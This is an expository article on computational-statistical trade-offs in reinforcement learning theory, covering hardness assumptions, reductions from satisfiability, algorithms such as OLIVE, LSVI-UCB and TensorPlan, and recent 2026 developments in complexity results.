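# Computational-statistical trade-offs in reinforcement learning

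## Data and computing time in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and observing the rewards that follow. The program needs data, which it gathers from its environment, and computing time to process that data. Problems that require little data usually require little computing time too. In some problems, however, a modest amount of data is enough in principle to determine how to act well, but every known method of finding the answer takes an impractical amount of time. Computer scientists call this a computational-statistical gap. Since 2022 they have proved, under assumptions about which problems are computationally hard, that several gaps in reinforcement learning are unavoidable, and they have closed others by finding fast algorithms.

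### Markov decision processes

The usual model of an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a reward for taking each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of moving to each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The learner plays in episodes, each of which begins at a starting state and lasts at most H steps, where H is called the horizon. A policy is a rule that chooses an action from what the learner has observed. In an MDP, the rule needs only the current state and the step number.

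A combination lock that opens after one particular sequence of 30 left and right button presses can be modeled as an MDP with two actions and a horizon of 30. The reward is 1 if the lock opens after the last press and 0 otherwise. There are 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, possible sequences, so pressing buttons at random opens the lock about once in a billion episodes.

To compare policies, Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define the value of a policy π in state s at step h as the average total reward that π collects from there to the end of the episode:

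$$V_h^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,r_h + r_{h+1} + \cdots + r_H \;\middle|\; \text{state } s \text{ at step } h\,\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step t, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all randomness while the learner follows π. The function $Q_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same total for a learner who takes action a first and then follows π. V* and Q* are the values under optimal play. In the lock, V* is 1 in every state that the correct presses lead to, because the best continuation opens the lock, and 0 everywhere else. Q* is 1 for the correct button in those states and 0 for any other press. Anyone who knew Q* could open the lock by always pressing the button with the higher value.

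If the transition probabilities and rewards are known and the states are few, a computer can find V* and Q* by working backwards from the last step:

$$Q_h^*(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V_{h+1}^*(s')\right], \qquad V_h^*(s) = \max_a Q_h^*(s,a)$$

Here s′ is the next state, and the value after step H is zero. This method, dynamic programming, takes time polynomial in the number of states, actions and steps.

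Because a learner does not know the environment in advance, it can be expected to find only a near-optimal policy, one whose value at the starting state is within a small margin of V*. For a margin of 1/4, a policy for the lock must open it with probability at least 3/4. Sample complexity is the number of episodes or queries a learner needs to find such a policy, regardless of computing time.

For the lock, sample complexity depends on what the learner sees between presses. If a green light turns red at the first wrong press and stays red, the state is the number of presses so far and the colour of the light, which makes 61 states. The learner repeats the presses it already knows to be right and guesses the next ones. Each time the light turns red, the other button was the right one at that point, so the learner has the whole combination after at most 30 failed episodes. Without the light,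 the state can only be the record of presses so far. There are just over two billion such records, and only one of them earns a reward. No algorithm, however much computing power it has, can do better than trying one sequence after another, which takes about half a billion episodes on average.

Most practical environments have too many states to list, and the learner never sees most of them twice. Researchers therefore assume that the values follow a simple known form, which is called function approximation. In the linear version, a known vector of d numbers, called features, describes each state or state-action pair, and the optimal values are weighted sums of these features. For a state with features ψ(s), $V^*(s) = \theta_1\psi_1(s) + \cdots + \theta_d\psi_d(s)$, and Q* is the same sum, with the same weights, over the features ψ(s, a) of the state-action pair. The learner knows ψ but not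 the weights θ, so it has to find d numbers instead of billions of separate values. Where there are few states, each can have its own feature, and the assumption then loses no generality. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) points out that theorists had found many such assumptions under which little data suffices, but fast algorithms existed for only a few of them.

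### Ways of gathering data

Sample complexity also depends on how the learner may interact with the environment. Under episodic access, it can only play from the start of an episode. Under reset access, it can also return to any state it has already seen and continue from there. With a generative model, or simulator, it can choose any state and action, visited or not, and receive a random next state (and reward) drawn from the true probabilities.

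For the lock with the light, the worst case with episodic access is 30 failed episodes and a successful one, or 930 presses. With reset access, the learner can step back after each wrong press, so 60 presses are enough. With a generative model, the learner can query what the left button does at any position, such as after seven correct presses, without having made those presses. It can therefore find the combination in 30 queries, one per position.

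A learner with a generative model can use it to play ordinary episodes by requesting one next state after another. If no fast algorithm exists with a generative model, none exists under reset or episodic access either. An algorithm that needs only episodic access works under all three kinds of access. Kane and colleagues proved their hardness result in a setting where the learner can query the reward and next state for any state and action, in constant time per query.

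### Computational-statistical gaps

Reading a sample takes time, so a problem that needs exponentially many samples also needs exponential time. But a problem that needs exponential time may need few samples. The lock without a light becomes an example if a logical formula is engraved on its case. The formula has 30 variables, one for each press, and each is true for left and false for right. It is a string of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", each with three variables or their negations, and all the clauses must hold at once. Exactly one assignment satisfies the formula, and that assignment is the combination. The learner needs no failed episodes, but it has to solve the formula. With 30 variables a computer can test all of the roughly one billion assignments, but with 300 there are more assignments than atoms in the observable universe.

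The engraved lock is a toy example of a computational-statistical gap. A problem has such a gap when it can be solved from polynomially many samples but no polynomial-time algorithm solves it. The claim that no such algorithm exists usually depends on a stated hardness assumption. Statisticians knew of these gaps before reinforcement learning theorists, for instance in the planted clique problem, where the task is to find a group of mutually connected nodes hidden in a large random network.

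More data can sometimes reduce the computing time. If the engraved lock regains its light, a learner can skip the formula and find the combination in 31 quick episodes. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) reserve the word "tradeoff" for cases of this kind. Their example is a prediction problem in which each useful data point contains a formula with n variables and one bit of an encoded version of its solution. A learner with one such point can slowly solve the formula by brute force, while a number of points proportional to n is enough to read the solution quickly off the bits. More data doesn't help in this way when the engraved lock has no light, since a polynomial number of extra episodes rules out only a polynomial number of sequences. Blanc and colleagues call such problems intractable. The hardness result of Kane and colleagues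 is also of this kind, because it excludes every polynomial-time algorithm, however many samples the algorithm draws in that time.

### Proof by reduction

Nobody can yet prove that solving such formulas takes a long time. Theorists instead prove that if a learning problem has a fast algorithm, then so does a well-known problem believed to be hard. They do this with a reduction, a procedure that solves one problem using a solver for another. The engraved lock example is simple enough to show every step of a reduction.

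Suppose a fast algorithm could open all engraved locks. We could then use it to decide whether a formula φ with v variables and at most one solution has a solution. We simulate a lock with v steps and φ engraved on its case. Whenever the algorithm presses a sequence of buttons, we read the presses as an assignment, check it against each clause, and give a reward of 1 if all the clauses hold. We can do this without knowing the solution, because checking an assignment is easy. When the algorithm stops or has used up its guaranteed running time, we test the sequence it proposes and answer yes if it satisfies φ and no otherwise. A yes is always correct, and a no is wrong only when the algorithm, which may use random choices, has failed on a lock that does open. So if no fast algorithm can decide whether such formulas have a solution, no fast algorithm can open all engraved locks.

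The engraving makes this easy, but it also makes the example artificial, because the formula is put in the data by design. Without the engraving or the light, the lock is hard to open because the learner needs many samples, so there is no computational-statistical gap. Kane and colleagues had to build an environment from φ in which the optimal values are linear in a small number d of features, so that a few samples are enough, and a good policy still reveals the solution. They showed that an algorithm with running time $d^q$ for their two-action learning problem would solve formulas with v variables and at most one solution in time $v^{O(q^2)}$, which is polynomial whenever q is a constant.

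### The hardness assumptions

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula with three variables per clause has a satisfying assignment. It belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Lance Fortnow explains in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that 3-SAT and tens of thousands of other problems all reduce to one another, so either all of them have fast algorithms or none does. P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. RP extends it to randomized algorithms, like the formula-solver above, that may wrongly answer no with bounded probability but never wrongly answer yes.

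Learning algorithms are generally randomized, so hardness proofs in reinforcement learning assume that NP ≠ RP. This implies that P ≠ NP, and nearly all complexity theorists believe both. Valiant and Vazirani proved that, unless NP = RP, no randomized polynomial-time algorithm can decide satisfiability even for Boolean formulas with at most one satisfying assignment.

NP ≠ RP rules out only polynomial running times, so it is compatible with a running time of $v^{\log v}$. To prove stronger lower bounds, theorists turned to the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis (rETH), the assumption that for some constant c > 0, no randomized algorithm decides 3-SAT with v variables in time $2^{cv}$. The original hypothesis, ETH, is the same statement for deterministic algorithms.

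These are worst-case assumptions. They allow an algorithm to solve nearly every formula quickly, as long as it fails on some. Average-case assumptions concern instances drawn at random, and the one that recurs in reinforcement learning is learning parities with noise (LPN). The task is to recover a secret string of bits from random linear equations modulo 2, some of whose answers are flipped. For a secret of three bits, the equations might be

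$$s_1 + s_2 = 1, \qquad s_2 + s_3 = 1, \qquad s_1 + s_3 = 1 \pmod 2.$$

The left-hand sides add up to 0 because each bit appears twice, but the right-hand sides add up to 1. At least one answer is therefore wrong, and it is impossible to tell which from the equations.

Without noise, one can find the secret quickly with school algebra, by adding equations to eliminate unknowns. With noise, each addition makes errors more likely. If a tenth of the answers are wrong, the sum of 20 equations is correct only about 50.6% of the time, barely better than chance. Yet 1,000 equations in 100 unknown bits are enough to identify the secret, because the true secret satisfies about 900 of them and any other candidate about 500. A search through all 2¹⁰⁰ candidates would therefore find it. So LPN itself has a computational-statistical gap, if it is as hard as it seems.

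The precise assumption in *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) is that, for a fixed noise rate below one half, no randomized polynomial-time algorithm recovers a uniformly random secret with constant probability once the secret is long enough. In 2003, Blum, Kalai and Wasserman published a method that is faster than exhaustive search, with a running time that is sub-exponential but well above polynomial. *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) applies this method to a variant with adversarial noise.

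The assumption that LPN is hard is stronger than NP ≠ RP, because if NP equalled RP, a fast algorithm could find the candidate that satisfies the most equations, and LPN would be easy. Theorists accept the extra risk because learning problems involve random data, which makes worst-case assumptions awkward to use. Blanc and colleagues also describe a formal obstacle, due to Applebaum, Barak and Xiao. Proving by certain standard reductions that NP-hardness makes prediction intractable would have consequences for complexity theory that most researchers consider very unlikely. Random equations also suit environments with rich observations, such as Block MDPs, in which each observation reveals one of a few hidden states through an unknown decoder. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026) gives a reduction meant to base the hardness of LPN at low noise rates on a worst-case problem.

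### The assumptions in December 2026

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. NP ≠ RP is also open, since proving it would prove P ≠ NP.

In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two long-standing conjectures about precise running times, building on a proof by an internal Anthropic model. One of the paper's algorithms finds three numbers that sum to zero among n integers in time $n^{1.9992}$, and the other finds the shortest paths between all pairs of n points in time $n^{2.9995}$. The conjectures were that these exponents could not be lower than 2 and 3, respectively. Such small changes in an exponent do not affect gaps between polynomial and super-polynomial time.

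The refutation of ETH later that month does bear on reinforcement learning. OpenAI announced an algorithm that solves 3-SAT with n variables in time about $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, as Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A computer-checked Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound. A day later, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a similar result with a deterministic algorithm. A deterministic algorithm is a randomized one that makes no random choices, so rETH is false too.

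None of this makes 3-SAT easy in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. But a theorem that assumes rETH, though still a valid implication, no longer supports its conclusion, because rETH is false. The conclusion may still be true, as Fortnow stresses, but it needs a new argument, which the old proof sometimes supplies. For example, Kane and colleagues used rETH to prove a bound slightly above polynomial, but their calculation requires only that no randomized algorithm solve formulas with at most one solution in time $2^{O(v/\log v)}$. The new algorithms are slower than that, so they do not refute this weaker premise.

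William Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), suggests replacing ETH with the hypothesis that, for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $2^{n^c}$. A randomized version would be enough for much of what theorists want. If a reduction turns v variables into a learning problem with $d = v^k$ features, this hypothesis rules out learning in time $2^{d^{c/k}}$, which is still exponential in a power of d. Gasarch also explains why confidence in P ≠ NP is better supported than confidence in ETH was. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, while ETH was supported by no comparable theorem, only by the failure of many attempts to refute it.

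LPN has no such theorem behind it either, but as of 5 December 2026 nobody has published a polynomial-time algorithm for it. That day, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell how far the methods reach, but they said the newer US post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, are unaffected. Several of those standards use lattice problems, which are relatives of LPN with larger numbers in place of bits. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports a new quantum attack on some structured versions of these problems but no better attack by ordinary computers. Theorists still build on lattice problems. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision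 Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026), which appeared in November, after the refutation of ETH, derives the hardness of several prediction problems from a lattice assumption.

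## Why the algorithms that need little data are slow

A learner that assumes a particular form for the value functions starts with a set of candidates, called a function class. If the assumption is right, the class contains the optimal value function Q*, and the learner has to find Q* or another function that leads to an equally good policy. Suppose Q* is a weighted sum of ten features and a computer stores each weight in 30 bits. The weights take up 300 bits, so the class has 2³⁰⁰ members.

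### Data and time for 2³⁰⁰ candidates

A learner tests a candidate by comparing one of its predictions with measurements. Suppose each prediction is about the average of some quantity between 0 and 1, and the learner wants to know each average to within 0.1. Hoeffding's inequality implies that the average of m independent measurements misses by more than 0.1 with probability at most $2e^{-0.02m}$. For one candidate, 300 measurements bring this bound below 0.5%. For 2³⁰⁰ candidates, the bound on the probability that at least one estimate misses is 2³⁰⁰ times as large, and 10,700 measurements bring it below 0.5%. The learner can use the same measurements for every candidate, and doubling the number of candidates adds only about 35 measurements. The number of measurements needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

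Checking the candidate functions one by one takes time proportional to the size of the class itself. A computer that checked a billion billion functions per second would need more than 10⁶⁴ years to check 2³⁰⁰ of them. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, point out that neural networks with n neurons form a class whose size is exponential in n, so the data requirement grows polynomially in n while exhaustive search takes exponential time.

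Exhaustive search is not always necessary. If the learner has examples labelled with the right answers, least squares finds the weighted sum that fits them best by solving d linear equations. Reinforcement learning is harder because the learner sees only the rewards that its own actions earn, not the optimal values.

### Bellman error and OLIVE

What the learner can check is whether a candidate is consistent with itself. Q* obeys the recursion behind dynamic programming. Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable*, measure how far a candidate f departs from this recursion with the average Bellman error:

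$$\mathcal{E}(f,\pi,h) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,f(s_h,a_h) - r_h - f(s_{h+1},a_{h+1})\,\right]$$

Here the learner follows a policy π for the first h − 1 steps, then takes the actions that maximize f at steps h and h + 1. The function f is zero after the last step. For Q*, the error is zero for every π and h.

If the learner follows f's own policy $\pi_f$ from the start, the errors at the H steps add up to something useful. Each $f(s_{h+1},a_{h+1})$ appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so these terms cancel and leave

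$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathcal{E}(f,\pi_f,h) = f(s_1,\pi_f(s_1)) - V^{\pi_f}(s_1).$$

The right-hand side is the reward that f predicts minus the reward its policy earns. If the prediction is too high, f must have a Bellman error at some step.

The algorithm of Jiang and colleagues, OLIVE (Optimism Led Iterative Value-function Elimination), uses this fact. It starts with the whole function class and repeats the following steps:

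1. Among the surviving functions, choose the f that predicts the most reward from the starting state.
2. Play some episodes with f's policy and estimate its Bellman error at every step.
3. If the errors add up to nearly zero, stop and return this policy.
4. Otherwise, pick a step h where the error is large. Play more episodes with the same policy, but take a random action at step h.
5. Use these episodes to estimate the Bellman error at step h of every surviving function, and eliminate all functions whose error is not close to zero.

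Because the action in step 4 is random, the learner can test all the functions on one batch of episodes, even if their highest-valued actions at step h differ. For each function, it uses only the episodes in which the random action matched the function's highest-valued action, and weights them by the number of actions to compensate for the episodes it leaves out.

OLIVE never eliminates Q*, apart from errors due to chance, because the Bellman error of Q* is always zero. The f that OLIVE chooses therefore predicts at least as much reward as Q* does. When OLIVE stops, f's prediction is nearly correct, so f's policy earns nearly the optimal reward. Zero Bellman error alone would not guarantee a good policy. For example, if one action always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, a function that predicts 0 everywhere and breaks ties in favour of the worthless action has zero Bellman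 error. OLIVE would not choose it, because Q* predicts more.

The combination lock with the light shows how OLIVE works. The class has 2³⁰ functions, one for each possible combination, and each predicts a reward of 1. Suppose OLIVE picks one at random and the light turns red at the seventh press. The function predicts 1 before that press and 0 once the light is red, so its Bellman error at step 7 is 1. All the functions that choose the same button at step 7 have the same error, and OLIVE eliminates them. This halves the class, so OLIVE needs at most 30 rounds.

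### Bellman rank

In the lock without a light, the same procedure needs far too many rounds. A wrong combination produces no error until the last press, so each round eliminates at most two functions, the one OLIVE tried and the one that differs from it only in the last press. The class is no larger than before, so its size cannot explain the difference. Jiang and colleagues explain it with a quantity they call the Bellman rank.

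For each step h, imagine a table with a row for every function f, a column for every function f′, and the Bellman error $\mathcal{E}(f,\pi_{f'},h)$ in each cell. The rank of the table is the smallest M for which every cell is an inner product of two vectors with M entries each:

$$\mathcal{E}(f,\pi_{f'},h) = \langle \nu_h(f'),\, \xi_h(f)\rangle$$

The vector $\nu_h(f')$ depends only on the policy the learner follows before step h, and $\xi_h(f)$ depends only on the function it is testing. The Bellman rank is a bound M on the rank of all H tables.

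With the light, the lock is in one of two states at each step, green or red. The Bellman error is the probability of green times the function's error in green, plus the probability of red times its error in red. This is an inner product of two-dimensional vectors, so the rank is at most 2. By the same argument, the rank of any MDP with finitely many states is at most the number of states. Without the light, the state at the last step is the record of the first 29 presses. There are 2²⁹ possible records, about half a billion, and the rank equals this number.

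A low rank limits the number of rounds. Suppose first that the learner can measure Bellman errors exactly. Whenever OLIVE eliminates functions at step h after playing the policy of some function g, every survivor f satisfies $\langle \nu_h(g),\xi_h(f)\rangle = 0$. If OLIVE later chooses a survivor f and finds an error at the same step, then $\langle \nu_h(f),\xi_h(f)\rangle$ is not zero. So $\nu_h(f)$ cannot be a linear combination of the earlier vectors $\nu_h(g)$, since any such combination would give zero. Each elimination at step h therefore adds a linearly independent vector. An M-dimensional space holds at most M of these, so OLIVE runs at most MH rounds of elimination over all H steps. With noisy estimates, Jiang and colleagues replace linear independence with an argument about shrinking volumes, which adds a logarithmic factor.

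The total number of episodes is at most of the order of

$$\frac{M^2H^3K\log N}{\varepsilon^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where K is the number of actions, N the size of the class and ε the allowed loss of reward. Going from 2³⁰ functions to 2³⁰⁰ multiplies this bound by about ten. But steps 1 and 5 of OLIVE, as Jiang and colleagues describe them, go through the list of functions, so the same change multiplies the computing time by 2²⁷⁰. They call this the algorithm's biggest drawback.

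### Global optimism

A program can store the data instead of the list of surviving functions, and search for the function that predicts the most reward among those consistent with the data. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) calls this approach global optimism and notes that it leads to non-convex optimization problems even when the value functions are linear.

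The constraints are hard to solve because the Bellman error at step h contains the value of the best action at step h + 1, and which action is best depends on the weights the learner is looking for. If the learner knew the best action in each observed state, the constraints would be linear in the weights and a standard method could handle them. But the number of patterns of best actions can grow exponentially with the number of features d, and each pattern gives a different set of linear constraints.

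Later algorithms improved on OLIVE in other ways but kept this optimization step. ELEANOR (Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues, 2020, *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*) chooses the weights for all H steps at once, within error margins around least-squares estimates, to maximize the total reward predicted at the start. Zanette and colleagues left open whether this can be computed efficiently. In *Bellman Eluder Dimension*, Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi (2021) say that the corresponding step of their algorithm GOLF has no efficient solution in general. *Bilinear Classes* (2021) uses a single proof to cover its algorithm, BiLin-UCB, in many kinds of environment. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the proof bounds the number of episodes and not the amount of computation, because BiLin-UCB searches the whole function class in every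 round.

Some theorists treat such a search as a primitive operation. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (2026) defines a subroutine for planning over all the models that fit the data well enough and lists it separately from ordinary supervised learning.

### Local optimism and linear MDPs

When an MDP has few states, a learner can be optimistic with much less computation. It counts how often it has tried each action in each state, and adds to each pair's estimated value a bonus that shrinks as the count grows. It then runs dynamic programming as if the bonuses were real rewards. If the bonuses are suitable, then with high probability every estimate is at least as high as the true optimal value. This approach is called local optimism. The learner makes each estimate optimistic separately, so it doesn't have to search for one function that is optimistic overall.

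Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, extended this method to environments with any number of states. Their algorithm, LSVI-UCB, works in linear MDPs, where the rewards and the transition probabilities are both linear in the known features φ(s, a):

$$r_h(s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a),\theta_h\rangle, \qquad P_h(s'\mid s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a),\mu_h(s')\rangle$$

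The learner knows φ but neither θ nor μ. Since μ assigns a vector to every possible next state, it can contain infinitely many unknown numbers.

Before each episode, LSVI-UCB computes a value estimate for each step, starting from the last. At step h, it uses least squares to fit weights $w_h$ that predict the reward plus the estimated value of the next state from the features. Then it adds a bonus:

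$$Q_h(s,a) = \min\left\{\langle w_h,\phi(s,a)\rangle + \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^{\top}\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\; H\right\}$$

The matrix $\Lambda_h$ is the sum of $\phi\phi^{\top}$ over all the state-action pairs visited at step h so far, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix, and β is a constant. The square root is large for features unlike any seen before and small for familiar ones. If there are few states and each state-action pair has its own feature, $\Lambda_h$ contains the visit counts, each increased by 1 in the version that Jin, Wang and colleagues analyse. A pair tried 99 times gets a bonus of β/10, and an untried pair gets β.

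These bonuses work because the transitions are linear. For any function V of the next state, including one distorted by bonuses,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\mid s,a\right] = \sum_{s'}\langle\phi(s,a),\mu_h(s')\rangle V(s') = \Big\langle\phi(s,a),\ \sum_{s'}\mu_h(s')V(s')\Big\rangle.$$

The result is again linear in φ(s, a), with new weights that don't depend on s or a. The square root in the bonus is not linear in the features, but averaging over next states restores linearity before the next least-squares fit. The learner therefore needs to estimate only d weights at each step and never has to learn μ. If the environment guarantees only that Bellman backups of linear functions are linear, adding a bonus can make the backup non-linear, and the method can fail.

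LSVI-UCB takes on the order of d²AKT operations, where d is the number of features, A the number of actions, K the number of episodes and T = KH the total number of steps for horizon H. With 10 features, 2 actions, a horizon of 30 and 10,000 episodes, that is on the order of 600 billion operations, or minutes on an ordinary computer. OLIVE needs only polynomially many episodes in the same environments, because a linear MDP has Bellman rank at most d. But searching the class of 2³⁰⁰ functions would take it longer than the age of the universe.

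The bonuses initially seemed to require extra data. LSVI-UCB must guard against errors in a larger set of functions than the linear ones, and its regret, the total reward it loses while learning, is about √d times that of ELEANOR. However, *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) removed this factor with LSVI-UCB++, a fast algorithm that uses weighted least squares. Its regret matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors, so in linear MDPs a learner can be fast and use almost as little data as possible.

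### A hard step in an easy problem

*On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations* (Dann, Agarwal and colleagues, 2018) proves that no polynomial-time program can carry out OLIVE's steps in general unless P = NP, even in MDPs with few states and even if the learner knows every average exactly. The proof is a reduction from 3-SAT.

The construction turns a formula with n variables and m clauses into an MDP with 2n + m + 1 states. Each variable has two final states, one for "true" and one for "false". One of them gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, but the learner does not know which. Each clause has a state with seven actions, one for each way of setting its three variables that satisfies the clause. An action leads to one of the three final states that match its settings, each with probability 1/3. From the starting state, the learner can test a variable, which leads to one of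 its two final states at random. It can also visit a particular clause for a small penalty, or choose "solve", which leads to a random clause.

Once OLIVE has tested every variable, its data imply that the values of each variable's two final states add up to 1, because OLIVE records only their average. It then looks for the consistent value function that predicts the most reward. A function can predict a reward of 1 only if its policy chooses "solve" and every clause has an action whose three final states all have value 1. If one of a variable's states has value 1, the other has value 0, so the states with value 1 give a satisfying assignment. Conversely, any satisfying assignment gives a consistent function that predicts 1. So by finding the consistent function that predicts the most reward, OLIVE decides whether the formula has a solution.

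Dann and colleagues also showed that OLIVE can arrive at this set of data during a run. OLIVE's description doesn't specify which function to choose when several predict the same reward, or which step to use when several have large errors, and the proof assumes the least favourable choices. A better rule for ties might avoid these instances. Standard subroutines for classification, linear programming and regression would not help, because they already run in polynomial time when there are few states.

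Yet learning to act well in this MDP is easy. With 100 variables and 400 clauses, it has 601 states. If the learner tests each variable 20 times, it almost certainly sees both final states of every pair and learns which one gives the reward. It can learn where the 2,800 clause actions lead by trying each a few dozen times. Dynamic programming then finds a near-optimal policy almost instantly. Steier (2025) reports in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that, in general, an MDP with S states and A actions takes about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to learn, up to logarithmic factors.

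OLIVE has to solve the formula only because it computes the highest value the environment could have, given averages that don't show which final state gives a reward. A learner that keeps a separate estimate for each state avoids this computation. The rewards in the real environment can correspond to any assignment, including one that violates some clauses, so a near-optimal policy for this MDP need not reveal whether the formula has a solution. A proof that the learning problem itself is hard, such as that of Kane and colleagues, requires an environment in which a near-optimal policy does reveal this.

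Dann and colleagues' result thus rules out a fast implementation of OLIVE, but they note that it does not rule out fast reinforcement learning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a survey of learning from fixed datasets, observes that theorists often design efficient algorithms directly instead of approximating one that ignores computing time. LSVI-UCB, for example, builds on least-squares value iteration, a classical method much older than OLIVE.

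## Linear optimal values: hiding a satisfiability problem in a decision process

LSVI-UCB is fast because the transition probabilities in a linear MDP are linear in the features. A weaker assumption is that only the optimal values are linear. In the setting that Kane and colleagues proved hard, the learner knows a d-dimensional feature vector ψ(s) for each state and ψ(s, a) for each state-action pair. The optimal values V*(s) and Q*(s, a) are the inner products of these vectors with a single unknown weight vector θ. Transitions are deterministic, rewards are random, and there are only two or three actions. The horizon H is at most proportional to d. The learner must find a policy whose value is within 1/4 of the optimum, and the problem stays hard if 1/4 is replaced by any constant below 1.

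### Why few samples are enough

The linear Q*/V* model comes from *Bilinear Classes*, which also proves that polynomially many episodes suffice for it. A candidate consists of weights w for Q and weights θ for V at each step. Suppose the learner plays the policy of some candidate f and uses the data to test another candidate, g. The average Bellman error of g at step h is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_f}\left[\langle w_h,\phi(s_h,a_h)\rangle - r_h - \langle\theta_{h+1},\psi(s_{h+1})\rangle\right],$$

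where φ and ψ are the features of state-action pairs and of states. The true weights w* and θ* make this average zero, so subtracting their version of the expression removes the reward and leaves

$$\langle w_h - w_h^*,\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_f}[\phi(s_h,a_h)]\rangle - \langle\theta_{h+1}-\theta_{h+1}^*,\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_f}[\psi(s_{h+1})]\rangle.$$

This is an inner product of a vector that depends only on g and a vector that depends only on f. Both have as many entries as φ and ψ together, so the rank argument behind OLIVE applies. The algorithm BiLin-UCB needs on the order of $d^3H^6/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors, to come within ε of the optimum. This bound does not depend on the number of actions, because the learner takes f's action at step h instead of a random one.

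The argument depends on V* being linear. If only Q* were linear, the next-state value under g would be the maximum of $\langle w_{h+1},\phi(s_{h+1},a)\rangle$ over the actions a. This maximum is not linear in the weights, so the error would no longer split into two short vectors.

The linear form does not make BiLin-UCB's search for the most optimistic candidate easy, because every candidate must satisfy $\max_a\langle w,\phi(s,a)\rangle = \langle\theta,\psi(s)\rangle$ in every state. This condition is non-linear, and the number of states may be enormous.

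### Where even the sample bound fails

If we assume only that Q* is linear and there are exponentially many actions, a learner may need exponentially many queries, even with a generative model (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs*, 2020). *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021) showed that this can happen even when the number of actions is only the smaller of $d^{1/4}$ and $H^{1/2}$.

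In this environment, one of the 2ᵖ corners of a p-dimensional cube is secret. The learner moves from corner to corner. When it comes close to the secret one, the episode ends with the highest reward still available. Otherwise it must make another guess, far from the previous one, and the available reward shrinks. After the final guess, it receives a reward of 1 with exponentially small probability. The optimal value is a degree-four polynomial in the coordinates of the secret corner, so it is linear in about p⁴ features. But until a guess lands near the secret corner, the learner almost always receives rewards of 0, from which it learns almost nothing.

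With a fixed number of actions, polynomially many queries are enough. Weisz, Amortila and colleagues (2021), in *On Query-efficient Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability*, proved this for linear V* with an algorithm called TensorPlan. Like OLIVE, TensorPlan picks the candidate θ that predicts the most reward, plays its policy and tests it in the states it meets. If θ is right, then in every state at least one action a satisfies

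$$\delta_a(\theta) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\langle\theta,\psi(s')\rangle\right] - \langle\theta,\psi(s)\rangle = 0,$$

where r(s, a) is the average reward. Each $\delta_a$ is linear in θ, but the learner does not know which action should make it zero. TensorPlan therefore multiplies the expressions together, since at least one of them is zero exactly when their product is zero. With two actions, the condition $\delta_1(\theta)\,\delta_2(\theta)=0$ is quadratic in θ, but it is linear in the list of all products of two entries of the vector (1, θ). For ten features, that list has 11² = 121 entries.

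Each failed test therefore adds one linear equation that the right θ satisfies and the rejected candidate violates. If the learner knows all averages exactly, at most 121 tests can fail, by the same independence argument as for OLIVE. With A actions the limit is $(d+1)^A$, which is polynomial in d for fixed A. Weisz, Szepesvári and György extended TensorPlan to other assumptions. The table lists the results known in 2021, where "many actions" means at least the smaller of $d^{1/4}$ and $H^{1/2}$.

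| What is linear | Polynomially many samples, fixed number of actions | Polynomially many samples, many actions |
|---|---|---|
| V* and Q*, in all states | yes | yes |
| V* and Q*, only in states the learner can reach | yes | no |
| V* only | yes | no |
| Q* only, random transitions | open | no |
| Q* only, fixed transitions, random rewards | yes | no |
| Q* only, fixed transitions, fixed rewards | yes | yes |

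The first two rows differ even though a learner never visits the unreachable states. An assumption about all states lets the learner discard every candidate that is inconsistent at even one state. To test candidates on only the reachable states, it would have to know which states those are.

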